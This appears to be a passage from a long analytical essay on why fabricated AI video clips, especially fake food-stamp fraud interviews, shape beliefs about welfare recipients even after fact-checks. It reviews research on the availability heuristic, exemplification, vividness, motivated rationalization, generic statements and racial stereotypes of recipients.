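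This result is evidence against the idea that exposing a fabrication discredits its source. Viewers of the Atlanta clip learn about the channel from a fact-check after they have watched the interview, and in the experiment, information about credibility had no effect by that point. Learning that a whole interview is fabricated may still affect people more than learning that a story came from a blogger.

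The gap explanation also suggests that an ordinary fact-check can leave a gap. It explains where the clip came from (someone made it with Sora), but a viewer may have used the clip to explain something else, such as why the program costs so much. For that purpose, "the woman isn't real" removes an explanation without replacing it, as the correction about the empty closet did. Participants in these experiments did not judge groups, so this is an extrapolation.

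Defenders of fact-checking reply that corrections usually remove more of misinformation's influence than they leave behind. In the analysis by Chan, Jones and colleagues, the effect of corrections was 1.14 to 1.33, while the influence that survived them was 0.75 to 1.06. Simmons' figures for science show the same pattern with a smaller gap. Walter and Tukachinsky's *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (2020) gives the most favorable estimate. It combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining correlation of 0.05, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.1. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that debunking reduces misperceptions without eliminating them.

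The reply holds on average, but not in the warehouse case, where a bare correction removed only a small part of the claim's influence. The difference may come partly from the questions people were asked, since they can reject a claim when asked about it directly and still rely on it when asked about something else. The evidence on impressions of a person is mixed. *Did he or didn't he?* suggests that a retracted allegation may keep its influence only when it fits with the other things people have read about that person. The Atlanta clip fits an old stereotype, so by that reasoning its influence could well survive a fact-check.

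### What the participants had to judge

Almost all of this evidence comes from studies that measured the same belief the correction addressed. French participants in the ten-country experiment rated the statement that, according to scientists, vaccinated people are more contagious than others, and the fact-check they read rebutted that same general claim. The experiment therefore supports correcting general claims directly, but it did not test whether people would change their minds about the vaccinated after learning that one contagious patient was invented. The warehouse students drew conclusions about a single fire, and nobody asked them how often warehouses store paint carelessly.

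*Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation* (2025) similarly criticizes the whole field for focusing too much on whether people find misinformation accurate and too little on what they infer from it. Porter and colleagues did measure attitudes to vaccines, and found no effect of their corrections.

Wack and colleagues studied perceptions of how common a belief is, rather than a behavior, by asking participants to estimate whether their fellow citizens would believe each false claim about the Olympics. People who had earlier seen a claim in a fact-check thought others were slightly more likely to believe it (*d* = 0.125). A fact-check may suggest that a claim is popular enough to need checking, so even a successful correction can move readers' estimates about a population in the wrong direction.

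## The view that vivid examples set the estimate

Anna had kept a count, so she could drop five discredited clips from it. Most people keep no count. When asked how common benefit selling is, they put together an answer on the spot from whatever they remember, and they may remember the Atlanta woman long after they have forgotten who debunked her.

On the second view, a viewer sees a case and remembers it better than they would a statistic. Later, when considering how common such cases are, the viewer recalls it easily and takes that ease as a sign that they are common. A fact-check changes what the viewer believes about the clip, but it may not make the clip any harder to remember.

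### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

The last two steps are known as the **availability heuristic**. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how frequent something is, or how probable an event is, by how easily instances come to mind. For example, someone might estimate the divorce rate in a town by thinking of divorced acquaintances. The method usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes a case memorable.

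In one of their experiments, participants listened to a recording of 39 names. Nineteen belonged to very famous people of one sex, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and twenty to less famous people of the other sex, such as William Fulbright. One group then wrote down all the names they could remember, recalling on average 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. Another group had to say whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of the 99 people in it wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

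Participants may have made this error by treating the names they recalled as a fair sample of the list. Famous people made up 49% of the list but 59% of the recalled names (12.3 out of 20.7), so anyone who did this would have picked the wrong sex.

The same thing could happen to Carla. Suppose she really has known forty recipients, two of whom sold their benefits. Sellers are memorable, so assume for illustration that each has a 50% chance of coming to mind when someone asks her, while each of the other 38, who only bought groceries, has a 10% chance. On average she will think of one seller and 3.8 others. If she judges by those alone, she will say that 1/4.8, or 21%, of recipients sell, although the true share among the people she has known is 5%. If she also counts the Atlanta woman, whom she is certain to remember, her estimate rises to 2/5.8, or 34%.

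Tversky and Kahneman argued that people can be misled like this without going through their memories one by one, because sensing how easy the search would be is enough. They also showed that people are good at sensing this. They gave participants seven seconds to look at nine letters and guess how many words they could make from them in two minutes. Across sixteen such problems, the average guesses correlated at 0.96 with the average number of words participants produced.

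Whether people rely on availability depends partly on how the problem is presented. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman drew a grid of six rows, each with five X's and one O, and asked about paths that run from top to bottom through one symbol in each row. The share of paths with six X's is (5/6)^6, or 33%, and the share with five X's and one O is 6 × (1/6) × (5/6)^5, or 40%. Yet 54 of 73 people thought that the all-X paths were more numerous, presumably because such paths are easier to trace. The researchers then presented the same problem as a card game, in which six players each draw from a deck that is five-sixths X's. This time 71 of 82 people correctly judged that five X's and one O would come up more often. People may not have calculated in this version either, since five X's and one O looks like the deck. But the wording gave them the overall proportion, while the grid showed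 them individual paths, much as a fifteen-second interview shows viewers an individual person.

These errors have limits. When the same researchers read out pairs of personality traits and asked how often each pair had appeared, the answers were generally accurate, with a slight but systematic bias. They also stressed that availability is only one of the ways people judge frequency.

### Imagined cases

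Some events, such as a particular couple's divorce or an accidental war, have no frequency to count. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge the probability of such events by trying to construct a story that leads to them. If a story comes easily, or one story is especially compelling, the event seems probable. They added that many people must have felt that an accidental nuclear war was more likely after seeing a film that vividly portrayed one.

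This passage matters most for fabricated clips, because the audience of such a film knows that the war did not happen. It is also one of the least supported in the paper, because Tversky and Kahneman appealed to their readers' own experience and reported no experiment on films. They described a similar effect, the feeling of danger after passing an overturned car, as temporary.

Tversky and Kahneman did have experimental evidence from puzzles that people count cases they construct for themselves. They showed participants two patterns of X's, one with three rows of eight and the other with nine rows of two, and asked which contained more paths from top to bottom. Each contains 512, since 8^3 = 2^9. Forty-six of 54 people saw more in the first pattern, where paths are short and easy to picture, and the median estimates were 40 and 18. Nobody could have remembered these paths, so participants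 must have judged by how easily they could make them up. This is weak evidence about how people make a judgment about forty million people, and separate experiments are needed to test whether an example still influences someone who knows it is invented.

### Exemplification theory

Journalists often rely on single cases, and communication researchers built a theory around this habit. **Exemplification theory** holds that such cases, called exemplars, shape people's judgments about a whole issue more strongly than general information does. The resulting shift in judgment is the **exemplification effect**. *Exemplification in Communication* (Zillmann and Brosius, 2000) deals mainly with news but also covers fiction and "quasi-fiction."

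Zillmann (2020), in *Effects of Danger Exemplification on Risk Perception and Protective Behavior*, argues that dangerous incidents compel attention and that people commit them to memory with little or no thought. Those that arouse strong emotion enter long-term emotional memory. When people later encounter or merely think about a similar danger, they recall the incidents involuntarily. Because the incidents are so easy to recall, they tend to outweigh abstract information that is usually more reliable.

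Zillmann also expects exemplars to gain influence over time relative to other information. Carla's case shows why this might happen. Suppose that after some months the ordinary recipients she has known are only half as likely to come to mind, while the sellers and the Atlanta woman are as memorable as before. She now thinks of two sellers and 1.9 others, so her estimate rises from 34% to 51% even though she has learned nothing new.

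Most of the experiments that Zillmann charts concern danger, such as carjackings and unsafe roller coasters, so applying the theory to beliefs about what kind of people receive food stamps extends it somewhat beyond that evidence. News media do, however, use exemplars often. Lefevere, De Swert and Walgrave (2011), in *Effects of Popular Exemplars in Television News*, cite a count in which half of American television news reports contained at least one exemplar. In Belgium, ordinary people rose from 27% to 37% of all speakers in the main newscasts between 2003 and 2007.

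Journalists rarely choose such people at random. *Can a Single Incident Create an Issue?* (1999), a study of German television magazine shows, found that producers routinely used examples that confirmed the story's angle, often with vague generalizations that gave viewers little chance of judging how large the problem was. The maker of the Atlanta clip only had to copy this format, from which viewers had already learned to treat one person on a sidewalk as representative of many.

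### One welfare recipient

The experiment closest to the food-stamp clips dates from 1980, when the psychologists Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett had people read about one woman on welfare. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, they told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare, told others that she was atypical, and told a control group nothing about how typical she was.

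Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes* reports that reading the story made attitudes toward welfare less positive, whether the researchers had called the woman typical or atypical. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct a vivid example by pointing out that it is unrepresentative. Readers who were told that the woman was atypical had good reason to discount her story, and they had been told by the researchers themselves.

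The experiment measured attitudes toward a group, not estimates of how many people in the group behave like the woman in the story. A reader could come away liking welfare less and still give the same figure as before when asked what share of recipients cheat. Ben's view of what such people are like may also be an attitude rather than an estimate.

### Cases against figures

Other experiments did ask about shares. In 1994 Hans-Bernd Brosius and Anke Bathelt reported five experiments in which people received general information about how opinion on an issue was divided, together with statements from individuals that sometimes agreed with that information and sometimes conflicted with it. People's impressions of public opinion followed the individual statements, and the general information had almost no effect.

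Scherr, Müller and Fast (2013), in *Do Third-Person Perceptions Amplify Exemplification Effects?*, report that the effects in that work range from *d* = 0.49 to *d* = 1.09, depending on the topic. These effects are large for persuasion research. They concern beliefs about what members of a population think, rather than what they do.

Participants' own opinions changed less than their impressions of other people's opinions, a pattern that Scherr and colleagues describe as consistent across this research. The usual explanation is that people can draw on experience and convictions when stating their own opinions but know little about what everyone else thinks. If so, the effect is likely to appear with food stamps, at least among viewers who know no recipients.

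The clearest test of how cases affect an estimate of a real quantity is the study of American farmers that Zillmann and three colleagues published as *Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* (1996). They wrote several versions of a news report about the plight of family farmers, a minority of whom were failing. The general information about the problem was either precise or imprecise. The case histories came in three mixtures:

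| Version | Case histories in the report |
|---|---|
| Selective | Only failing farms |
| Blended | A mixture of failing and successful farms |
| Representative | Failing and successful farms in their true proportions |

Readers then estimated how many farms were failing, either shortly after reading or one or two weeks later. Those who had read the representative version were the most accurate, and those who had read the selective version were the least accurate, even though the selective version also contained general information that could have corrected them. The delay did not change this pattern.

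The farmers study complicates Zillmann's theory in two ways. The theory implies that exemplars should influence estimates more as the dry facts fade from memory, but the effects in the study neither grew nor shrank over time. The readers with the most accurate estimates had also read case histories, so concrete stories did not prevent a good estimate when the mixture was right. The selection of stories misled people, which is the same problem that appeared earlier in the arithmetic of posted clips.

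Scherr and colleagues cite studies in which general information influenced people's opinions and perceptions of reality more than exemplars did, and others in which people's skill with numbers affected how they handled it. The finding that base rates have almost no effect therefore describes some experiments well but doesn't always hold.

### People in the street

The woman in the Atlanta clip is presented as an ordinary person whom a reporter happened to stop. Lefevere and his colleagues tested how much that role matters. They produced a television news item about a decision by the Belgian municipality of Kontich to invest in highway exits, which would delay its planned bike paths. A professional crew filmed it, a journalist from the main broadcaster voiced it, and the microphone was identical to the real one. They placed the item inside a genuine news broadcast and showed it to members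 of an online panel.

Each viewer saw one of six versions, in which three people in the street, a university expert or a local politician argued for either the roads or the bike paths. Viewers then rated on a five-point scale which investment they favored. More than 200 people saw each version in full, and the researchers told them only later that the item was fabricated.

Ordinary people had more influence than experts, and considerably more than politicians. Lefevere and colleagues say this is because viewers see ordinary people as similar to themselves, trust them not to be selling anything, and find their accounts vivid.

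In the raw answers, support for bike paths was lowest (52.9%) after people in the street had defended the roads, but highest (69.7%) after an expert had defended the bike paths. The advantage of ordinary speakers was clearer once the researchers accounted for each viewer's prior opinion. The versions with ordinary people also had three speakers where the others had one, as is usual in real news. Most importantly, the experiment measured viewers' own opinions on a local policy, so it shows that invented passers-by can sway people who take them for real, but not that viewers concluded anything about how many residents of Kontich agreed with the passers-by.

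Scherr and colleagues offer a reason why a single voice might affect beliefs about a population even if memory plays no part. They showed 112 German students a page from a website for rating professors. On it, one student praised or criticized a fictitious professor and reported that the other thirteen students in the course thought well or badly of him. The single comment had a stronger effect on participants who believed that the media influence other people more than themselves, particularly on their judgments of what students in general thought.

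These participants may have reasoned that others would read the comment and come to agree with it. That inference doesn't involve availability, but it can explain only beliefs about opinions. A clip may convince Carla in this way that many people now think badly of recipients, but not that more recipients sell their benefits.

### How large the effect is on average

A meta-analysis of 26 studies with 5,480 people found that messages featuring exemplars were more persuasive than messages offering base rates or no exemplars, with an average effect of 0.26. This confirms that single cases influence people, but the analysis measured how far people moved toward the message, not how much their estimates about a group shifted.

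A second meta-analysis examined the outcomes separately and found the strongest effects on judgments of how frequent something is and of what the public thinks, as the availability account predicts. But these effects were less robust once the analysts accounted for many of the measurements not being independent. If an experiment asks the same hundred people five similar questions, the five results tend to rise and fall together, and anyone who counts them as five separate experiments will be too confident in the average. The evidence is therefore best for the kind of belief that matters here, but weaker than the number of published findings suggests.

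### Whether vividness matters

Exemplars are supposed to work because they are vivid. Psychologists usually call information vivid if it is emotionally interesting, concrete, and close to the person in time, space or the senses. A realistic video of an angry woman at a checkout has all of these qualities, so it ought to be an especially powerful exemplar.

For a long time, experiments did not support this view. An early review of laboratory evidence concluded that the effect of vividness was "weak if existent at all." In two other experiments, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but their own attitudes changed no more than those of people who had received dull ones. The researchers suggested that the effect was an illusion. In one study, a concrete recording of an editorial convinced listeners less than an abstract version, perhaps because the colorful details distracted them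 from the argument.

*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) combined 43 experiments with a total of 7,575 participants. Vivid messages had more influence than plain ones on attitudes (*d* = 0.31) and intentions (*d* = 0.39). So the effect probably exists, but it is modest on average.

Even that may be too high. Blondé and Girandola found 57 eligible articles but left out 30 because the full text or the necessary data were missing. They also excluded studies that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages, which are the studies most likely to have found little or no effect.

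It is also uncertain whether vivid information changes judgments because people remember it better. In one experiment, it affected judgments only after a delay, as expected if people remember it longer. In another, photographs made arguments easier to recall and also changed judgments, but statistical modeling suggested that better recall did not cause the change.

People can also overgeneralize from examples that are hardly vivid. In *Learning Too Much From Too Little*, Bai, Uddenberg and colleagues (2025) showed participants computer-generated faces, each with the amount of money the person had supposedly donated. The faces varied in a feature that roughly corresponds to width. Across the full set, this feature was unrelated to generosity, but in many versions the researchers chose the first few examples so that the two seemed related. Some participants had to view the whole set, while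 others could stop as soon as they felt confident. Everyone then guessed how much people with new faces would donate.

Across six experiments with 1,565 people, participants picked up false stereotypes from as few as three examples. Those who could choose when to stop did so too early to discover that the pattern was accidental. These beliefs about a type of person came from small, selected samples of faces and dollar amounts, with no drama or emotion.

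This explanation is close to Fiedler's, since *Beware of samples!* traces the neglect of base rates, among other errors, to biased samples that people cannot correct for. If clips work because they are easy to remember, the memory will usually outweigh any further evidence that fact-checkers offer about recipients. If clips work because people stop looking too soon, showing them more cases, fairly chosen, should help, as it did for the readers of the representative farm stories and for the participants whom Bai and colleagues made to look at every face.

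### Whether people go by ease

Participants in the famous-names experiment found those names easier to recall, but they also recalled more of them. They could have based their judgments on the feeling of ease or on the number of names they recalled, and the experiment doesn't show which.

In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues separated the effect of how many examples people recall from the effect of how easily they recall them. They asked people to list either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive, and then to rate how assertive they were. Most people can easily think of six examples but struggle to think of twelve. Those who listed twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness, yet rated themselves as less assertive than those who listed six. The researchers concluded that people had taken the difficulty of the task as information about themselves. By the same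 logic, a viewer who tries to think of twelve recipients who sell their benefits might judge selling to be rarer than would a viewer who tries to think of two.

*Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* is a meta-analysis of 263 studies that used this method or variations on it. The average effect was medium-sized, but publication bias (the tendency of journals to favor positive results) may account for up to a third of it. In studies that followed the standard design, the feeling of ease explained only about a third to a half of the effect.

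Something else must explain the rest. People who struggle to find twelve examples may think of counterexamples. Ease may also make people more confident in the examples they have. Some experimenters drew attention to ease by asking about it just before they asked for the judgment, which may also matter.

As the theory predicts, the effect also depends on factors such as whether people already have firm attitudes and whether they can blame the difficulty on something else, like music playing in the room. Some researchers think the feeling of ease also matters less when people judge other groups than when they judge their own, because their feelings are less informative about strangers. If so, ease should influence viewers who know no food-stamp recipients less than the simplest version of the availability account implies.

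This makes the fourth step, in which people take ease of recall as a sign of frequency, the least secure part of the mechanism. It doesn't support the idea that people judge by base rates, because a memorable clip will mislead both people who count the cases that come to mind and people who go by how easily those cases come.

### When a case becomes an exception

People do not generalize from every example they remember. Research on how groups see one another suggests that an individual who seems typical of a group shapes impressions of the whole group more than one who seems atypical. Someone can admire or be appalled by a particular food-stamp recipient and still treat the recipient as an exception.

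This appears to conflict with the welfare experiment, in which it made no difference whether the researchers had called the woman atypical. One possible explanation is that readers can be told someone is atypical without seeing her that way. If the woman in the story matched what readers already imagined a welfare recipient to be, they may have kept seeing her as typical despite what the researchers said.

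The same asymmetry makes it hard to counter vivid examples with other examples. *The Effect of Counter-Exemplars* (2017) reviews attempts to reduce racial stereotyping by showing people members of a minority who contradict the stereotype, with mixed results. A video of a recipient who works two jobs may do less to lower an estimate than a video of a cheat does to raise it, because viewers can dismiss the hardworking recipient as an exception.

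Expectations also affect which cases people remember. When Tversky and Kahneman read out their pairs of personality traits, some pairs were traits that most people associate, such as "selfish" and "greedy," and others were not, such as "lucky" and "discreet." Given the first trait, participants could supply the second for 41% of the associated pairs and 19% of the others. They also overestimated how often the associated pairs had come up.

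Tversky and Kahneman used this to explain **illusory correlation**, the mistaken impression that two things occur together. In earlier experiments, Loren and Jean Chapman gave untrained people drawings by supposed patients along with the patients' symptoms. Participants reported that suspicious patients tended to draw peculiar eyes, a connection they expected but the material did not support. Some such impressions persisted even when the Chapmans arranged the material so that the opposite was true. By the same process, a viewer who already links welfare with cheating will remember the Atlanta woman better than one who does not, and will feel that he has seen more people like her.

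## The view that viewers already held the belief

If a viewer remembers the Atlanta woman because he already associated welfare with cheating, that association may explain the rest of his reaction too. Suppose that before the clip appeared, Ben already thought that half of all food-stamp recipients sell their benefits. He watches it, finds it typical and shares it, and then a fact-checker shows him that the woman doesn't exist. His estimate stays at 50% throughout. His memory hasn't failed, and the correction doesn't change his estimate because the clip was never one of his reasons for it.

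### The demand for reasons

The philosopher Dan Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, explains why someone like Ben would want such a clip anyway. He argues that people value beliefs for the comfort and approval they bring, as well as for their help in making good decisions. Economists usually focus on the help with decisions, which gives people an incentive to get their beliefs right. Believing that one's own side deserves to win is pleasant and signals loyalty, and a voter who is wrong about welfare loses little by it, because one voter has hardly any influence on policy.

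People can't believe something just because they want to. No amount of money could make someone simply decide to believe that the moon is made of cheese. People can bring themselves to believe what they want only if they find reasons that seem to show it is true, which Williams calls the **rationalization constraint**. When many people want the same belief, commentators, media companies and anonymous accounts compete to supply those reasons, and their audiences reward them with money, attention or prestige.

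This also helps answer a question Williams raised in *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding* (LSE, 2022): why are so many people badly misinformed if people are wary of deception and strictly false claims are only a small part of what most of them read? He argued that many of them had looked for support for what they preferred to think. Williams draws on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than commonly thought, and that false stories mostly succeed with audiences who already accept the conclusion. In *Misinformation on Misinformation* (2023), Sacha Altay and two colleagues wrote that misinformation often "preaches to the choir" and warned against treating views and likes as signs of belief.

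Williams cites a study by Nyhan and colleagues in which partisans accepted fact-checkers' finding that a claim favorable to their party was wrong, but supported the party as much as before. He takes this as a sign that they had used the claim to justify a conclusion they had already reached. But a voter who weighs many things honestly would also keep supporting a party after learning that one claim was false. The result doesn't always hold, either. Huo (2024), in *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season*, describes one study in which fact-checks of Donald Trump left Americans' views of him unchanged and another in which fact-checks changed how Australians felt about their politicians. Both studies measured opinions of politicians, not beliefs about how common something is in a group.

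If Williams is right, removing a false clip does not remove the demand for it. He points out that the reasons people look for can be true, and that partisan media rely far more on selecting true stories than on inventing false ones. A viewer who loses the Atlanta interview can replace it with genuine footage of a seller.

Ben's behavior doesn't fit this theory, though. Williams writes that people can't use information to justify a belief they want to hold if they know the information is inaccurate. The Atlanta clip should therefore work as a rationalization for Anna, who thinks it is real, but not for Ben, who knows it isn't. Ben shares it anyway, so he must be using it for something other than justifying a belief.

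### Public defenses of known fakes

In October 2024, after Hurricane Helene struck the southeastern United States, an image of a crying child in a boat, clutching a puppy, received millions of views on X. It was almost certainly AI-made. PolitiFact found several versions in which the child's clothes, the boat and the dog's markings differed, and in one the child had a malformed hand. Users attached a Community Note to the image, and Senator Mike Lee of Utah, who had shared it, deleted his post. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, left hers up. She wrote that she didn't know where the picture came from and that "honestly, it doesn't matter," because it was "emblematic of the trauma and pain people are living through."

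Taken literally, Kremer's general claim was true. Many people were suffering, and viewers could know that without a fabricated image. But 404 Media's *Hurricane Helene and the 'Fuck It' Era of AI-Generated Slop* describes people using the image to claim that Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and the federal disaster agency had failed the victims. A crying child in a flood is not evidence of that, since children would cry during a well-run rescue effort too. Because "emblematic" covers both claims, someone can post the picture to suggest that the government failed and defend it by saying that people were suffering.

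A case from the Philippines in June 2025 shows more clearly that the belief came before the clip. Allies of Vice President Sara Duterte, who was facing an impeachment trial, shared a video of two schoolboys who called the case politically motivated. According to AFP's *AI fakes duel over Sara Duterte impeachment in Philippines*, Senator Ronald dela Rosa praised the boys for understanding events better than adults, and Duterte's brother Sebastian said the clip proved that "liberals" lacked the support of the young. The boys were AI-generated. Dela Rosa responded, "Even if it's AI… I agree with the point." He had run the drug war of Duterte's father, so he very likely held that view before he saw the video.

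His defense works for only one of the two ways his side had used the video. A sound argument against the impeachment stays sound when a computer-generated boy makes it. Sebastian Duterte, however, had cited the boys as evidence of what young Filipinos think, and for that purpose it matters that they don't exist. The maker of the video seems to have understood this, because he claimed that he had collected the opinions from real students, as Fortune (2025) reported. If so, the boys represented a real but selected sample. A fabricated clip from the other side, in which an elderly fish seller attacked the Senate for protecting a rich politician, also had millions of views.

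People have defended fakes in 2026 as well. One reader commented "The message is real though" under Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video*, an article about a fictional scene in which the EU's Ursula von der Leyen gives orders to the Hungarian opposition leader Péter Magyar. In January, the White House defended an altered image by calling it a meme. The misinformation researcher David Rand told Fortune, in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), that this looked like an attempt to pass the image off as a joke. Kremer and dela Rosa stood by the message of the images they had shared, but someone who says he was joking hasn't admitted to any belief that a fact-checker could correct.

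### True in spirit

These defenders seem to feel no shame, and psychologists have studied why. Langdon, Helgason and colleagues, in *'It's not literally true, but you get the gist'*, distinguish the verbatim details of a statement from its gist, or overall meaning. People who know that the details are false may still think it acceptable to spread the statement because they consider it true "in spirit." This distinction resembles the one between event and typicality beliefs, although a gist can also be about a single person. The University of Colorado's *Voters view facts as flexible when it comes to political misinformation* (2025) summarizes a study in which many voters, asked about false statements by Trump, Biden and the Florida governor Ron DeSantis, similarly separated what was "factual" from what was "true" and excused the statements on moral grounds.

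Daniel Effron, who co-wrote the review, had tested a possible mechanism in three experiments in 2018, with 2,783 participants. They read political claims, such as that the crowd at Trump's inauguration was larger than the crowd at Barack Obama's, and were told that the claims were false. Some of them first considered how the claim could have been true, such as if the weather had been nicer. Everyone then judged how unethical it was to make the claim. Imagining the alternative made people more lenient when the falsehood suited their politics. When it didn't, the effect was smaller and less reliable, partly because participants found the imagined alternative implausible. Imagining that a falsehood might become true in the future also made people judge it less harshly, in six experiments with 3,607 participants from 59 nations, and made them more willing to share it.

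Effron's participants knew that the claims were false, so their leniency can't have come from believing that the events happened. Their existing beliefs affected which alternatives they found plausible, which fits the idea that the clip excuses a belief viewers already held. *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency* (Effron et al., 2024) argues more generally that people can imagine whatever fits their beliefs because nothing determines what might have been.

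But the experiments measured condemnation, not beliefs about how often anything happens. They help explain why Ben shares a clip he knows is fake, but not where his 50% came from. Langdon and colleagues also list imagination, along with prior knowledge and partisanship, among the things that increase belief in the gist. This complicates the argument, because a fabricated video shows viewers what they would otherwise have to imagine. A viewer who had never pictured a recipient selling her stamps has now seen it in a fifteen-second clip. If picturing something makes its gist more believable, the clip strengthens viewers' existing belief as well as excusing it.

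### Beliefs that no count can refute

A belief about a group can also survive correction because of its form. Ben probably thinks something like "people on food stamps sell them" rather than a specific percentage. That thought is a **generic statement**, a claim about a category that doesn't specify how many members it applies to.

People accept the generic statement "ducks lay eggs" but reject "ducks are female," although more ducks are female than lay eggs. They accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although fewer than 1% do. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman tested such statements in 2010 with invented animals. Some participants read a sentence such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated how many lorches had them. The average answer was about 95%. Others learned the percentage,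 which ranged from 10% to 90%, and then said whether the same sentence was true. The percentages at which they said yes averaged about 70%.

This second average makes people look stricter than they were. The five levels were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, so a participant who accepted the sentence at every level would score 50. One who accepted it only when at least half the lorches had purple feathers would score 70. Many participants accepted it at 10% or 30%.

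Cella and colleagues extended the test to sentences about groups of people. They asked 213 American adults about sentences like "Xs sleep under trees." For about half of the participants, the Xs were an unfamiliar group of people, and for the rest they were unfamiliar animals. The gap between what participants required to accept a sentence and what they inferred from it was about as large for groups of people as for animals. In a separate study, participants expected members of the human groups to differ from one another more than the animals did, yet generic sentences about people still led to equally broad conclusions.

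So, from a few cases, Ben can say without lying that recipients sell their food stamps, and a listener who knows nothing about recipients may conclude that nearly all of them do. Careful wording may not prevent this. The University of Michigan's *Generic statements widen the divide between political parties* (2023) reports that people often remember more careful claims about Democrats and Republicans as generic statements. Similarly, a viewer who hears that some recipients sell their food stamps could later remember that recipients sell them.

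Some generics are even harder to refute. When people read that ticks carry Lyme disease, they tend to take it as a claim about what ticks are disposed to do, and they estimate a lower share of carriers than they do for other generics. If Ben thinks of food stamp recipients this way, he believes they are the sort of people who would sell their benefits if they had the chance. Wilson's figure of 1.6% of benefits can't count against that, because Ben can reply that most recipients haven't found a crooked store yet.

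These two readings of a generic are harder to combine than they may seem. If Ben means that most recipients sell, a count can prove him wrong. If he means that they are disposed to sell, a count can't prove him wrong, but he hasn't said anything about how many do. He can defend his position only while it is unclear which he means.

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has proposed that people need the least evidence to accept a generic, such as "sharks attack people," when the trait is striking or dangerous. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* cites an experiment in which adults accepted 77% of such statements, although very few sharks attack anyone. This finding probably applies less to welfare fraud than to sharks. *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* (Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz, 2024) reports three experiments confirming that danger makes people more willing to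 accept a generic, but concludes that earlier work may have overestimated the effect. Cella and colleagues also cite a study in which people accepted threatening generics about social groups no more readily than flattering ones.

Counterexamples don't help much either. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* points out that one boy who ignores toy trucks refutes "all boys play with trucks" but not "boys play with trucks." Likewise, a recipient who spends her benefits on groceries refutes a claim about all recipients but not one about recipients in general.

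### The picture people already had

None of this proves that viewers of the food-stamp clips had a low opinion of recipients beforehand. The best evidence that many Americans did comes from the psychologist Jazmin Brown-Iannuzzi and her colleagues, who published *The Relationship Between Mental Representations of Welfare Recipients and Attitudes Toward Welfare* years before Sora existed. They wanted to see whom people picture when they think of welfare, without asking for a description. In tasks of this kind, participants look at pairs of faces blurred by random visual noise and choose the one that looks more like a member of the group. Averaging the chosen faces over many trials gives a rough portrait of the person they had in mind.

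A separate sample then judged the portrait of the average welfare recipient to be more African American than that of the average non-recipient, and closer to the stereotypes of both welfare recipients and African Americans. In a third study, participants were less willing to give benefits to the person in the recipient portrait than to the person in the non-recipient portrait. The recipient portrait matches the women in the Sora clips, so the makers of the clips probably didn't have to invent the stereotype.

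However, a person's portrait of a recipient doesn't show how common they think its features are among recipients. Black people make up about 13% of the US population and at least 24.7% of food-stamp participants, so even someone with accurate beliefs might picture a recipient as somewhat more likely to be Black than a non-recipient. The stereotyped features are harder to explain this way. *Racial Cues and Attitudes toward Redistribution* (Soroka, Harell and Iyengar, 2013) also cites research showing that Americans overestimate how many welfare recipients are Black, and that news media disproportionately show the poor as Black.

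The "welfare queen" stereotype goes back to Linda Taylor, a Chicago woman of ambiguous race who defrauded the government in the 1970s and whose misdeeds Ronald Reagan cited in his presidential campaign speeches. Her biographer Josh Levin, quoted in HuffPost's *This Racist SNAP Video Is Everywhere Online*, wrote that her "larger-than-life example" left an "indelible, inaccurate impression" of people on public aid. A fact-checker who asked only whether a woman in Chicago was cheating the welfare system would have had to answer yes. The mistake was to treat her as typical. A 2018 Congressional Research Service report found that investigators had established fraud by a food-stamp recipient in about 14 of every 10,000 participating households. This counts only proven cases, so the true share is higher, but Taylor was exceptional by any estimate.

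One case from the Fox News article shows how little the difference between real and fake matters to the stereotype. Fox's rewritten article treated the woman who said taxpayers were responsible for taking care of her child as apparently AI-generated. HuffPost reports that she was real and had been joking, and that someone had edited out the part that made this clear.

Tom Mould, a folklore professor who interviewed food-stamp recipients for a book on welfare stories, told HuffPost that people who hear a story that fits their resentment will share it and say, "Here's proof. See, I knew it." That reaction is the double-counting described earlier. Mould also suggested that so many of the clips take place in grocery stores because shoppers there see strangers pay with benefit cards and assume fraud if the stranger doesn't look poor to them. A person who does this finds a new supposed case on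 many shopping trips, without ever opening TikTok.

### What prior belief cannot explain

Beliefs that viewers already held can't fully explain the effects of clips and stories, because several experiments have given people beliefs about groups they had no prior opinion of. Cella's participants could not have had an opinion about people on an imaginary island, but one sentence was enough to give them one. Bai and colleagues' participants learned false stereotypes about face shapes from as few as three examples.

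Results about an invented group are the easiest to reconcile with this objection, because readers have no prior belief to counter the example. But the readers who estimated how many American farms were failing lived in the country they were judging. They didn't choose which version of the report to read, so those who read only about failing farms had no particular reason to start out more pessimistic than the others, yet they ended up further from the truth. The 1980 experiment is even harder to reconcile with this view, because the story of one woman on welfare made attitudes toward welfare less favorable among people who presumably already had opinions about it.

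Prior beliefs do seem to limit how far an example moves people. In the ten-country vaccine experiment, false claims had no detectable effect on the most skeptical third. The earlier arithmetic implies this, since the same case moves a firmly held estimate less. On this account, the clips have the least effect on the people who share them most eagerly and the most on a viewer who has never thought about food stamps.

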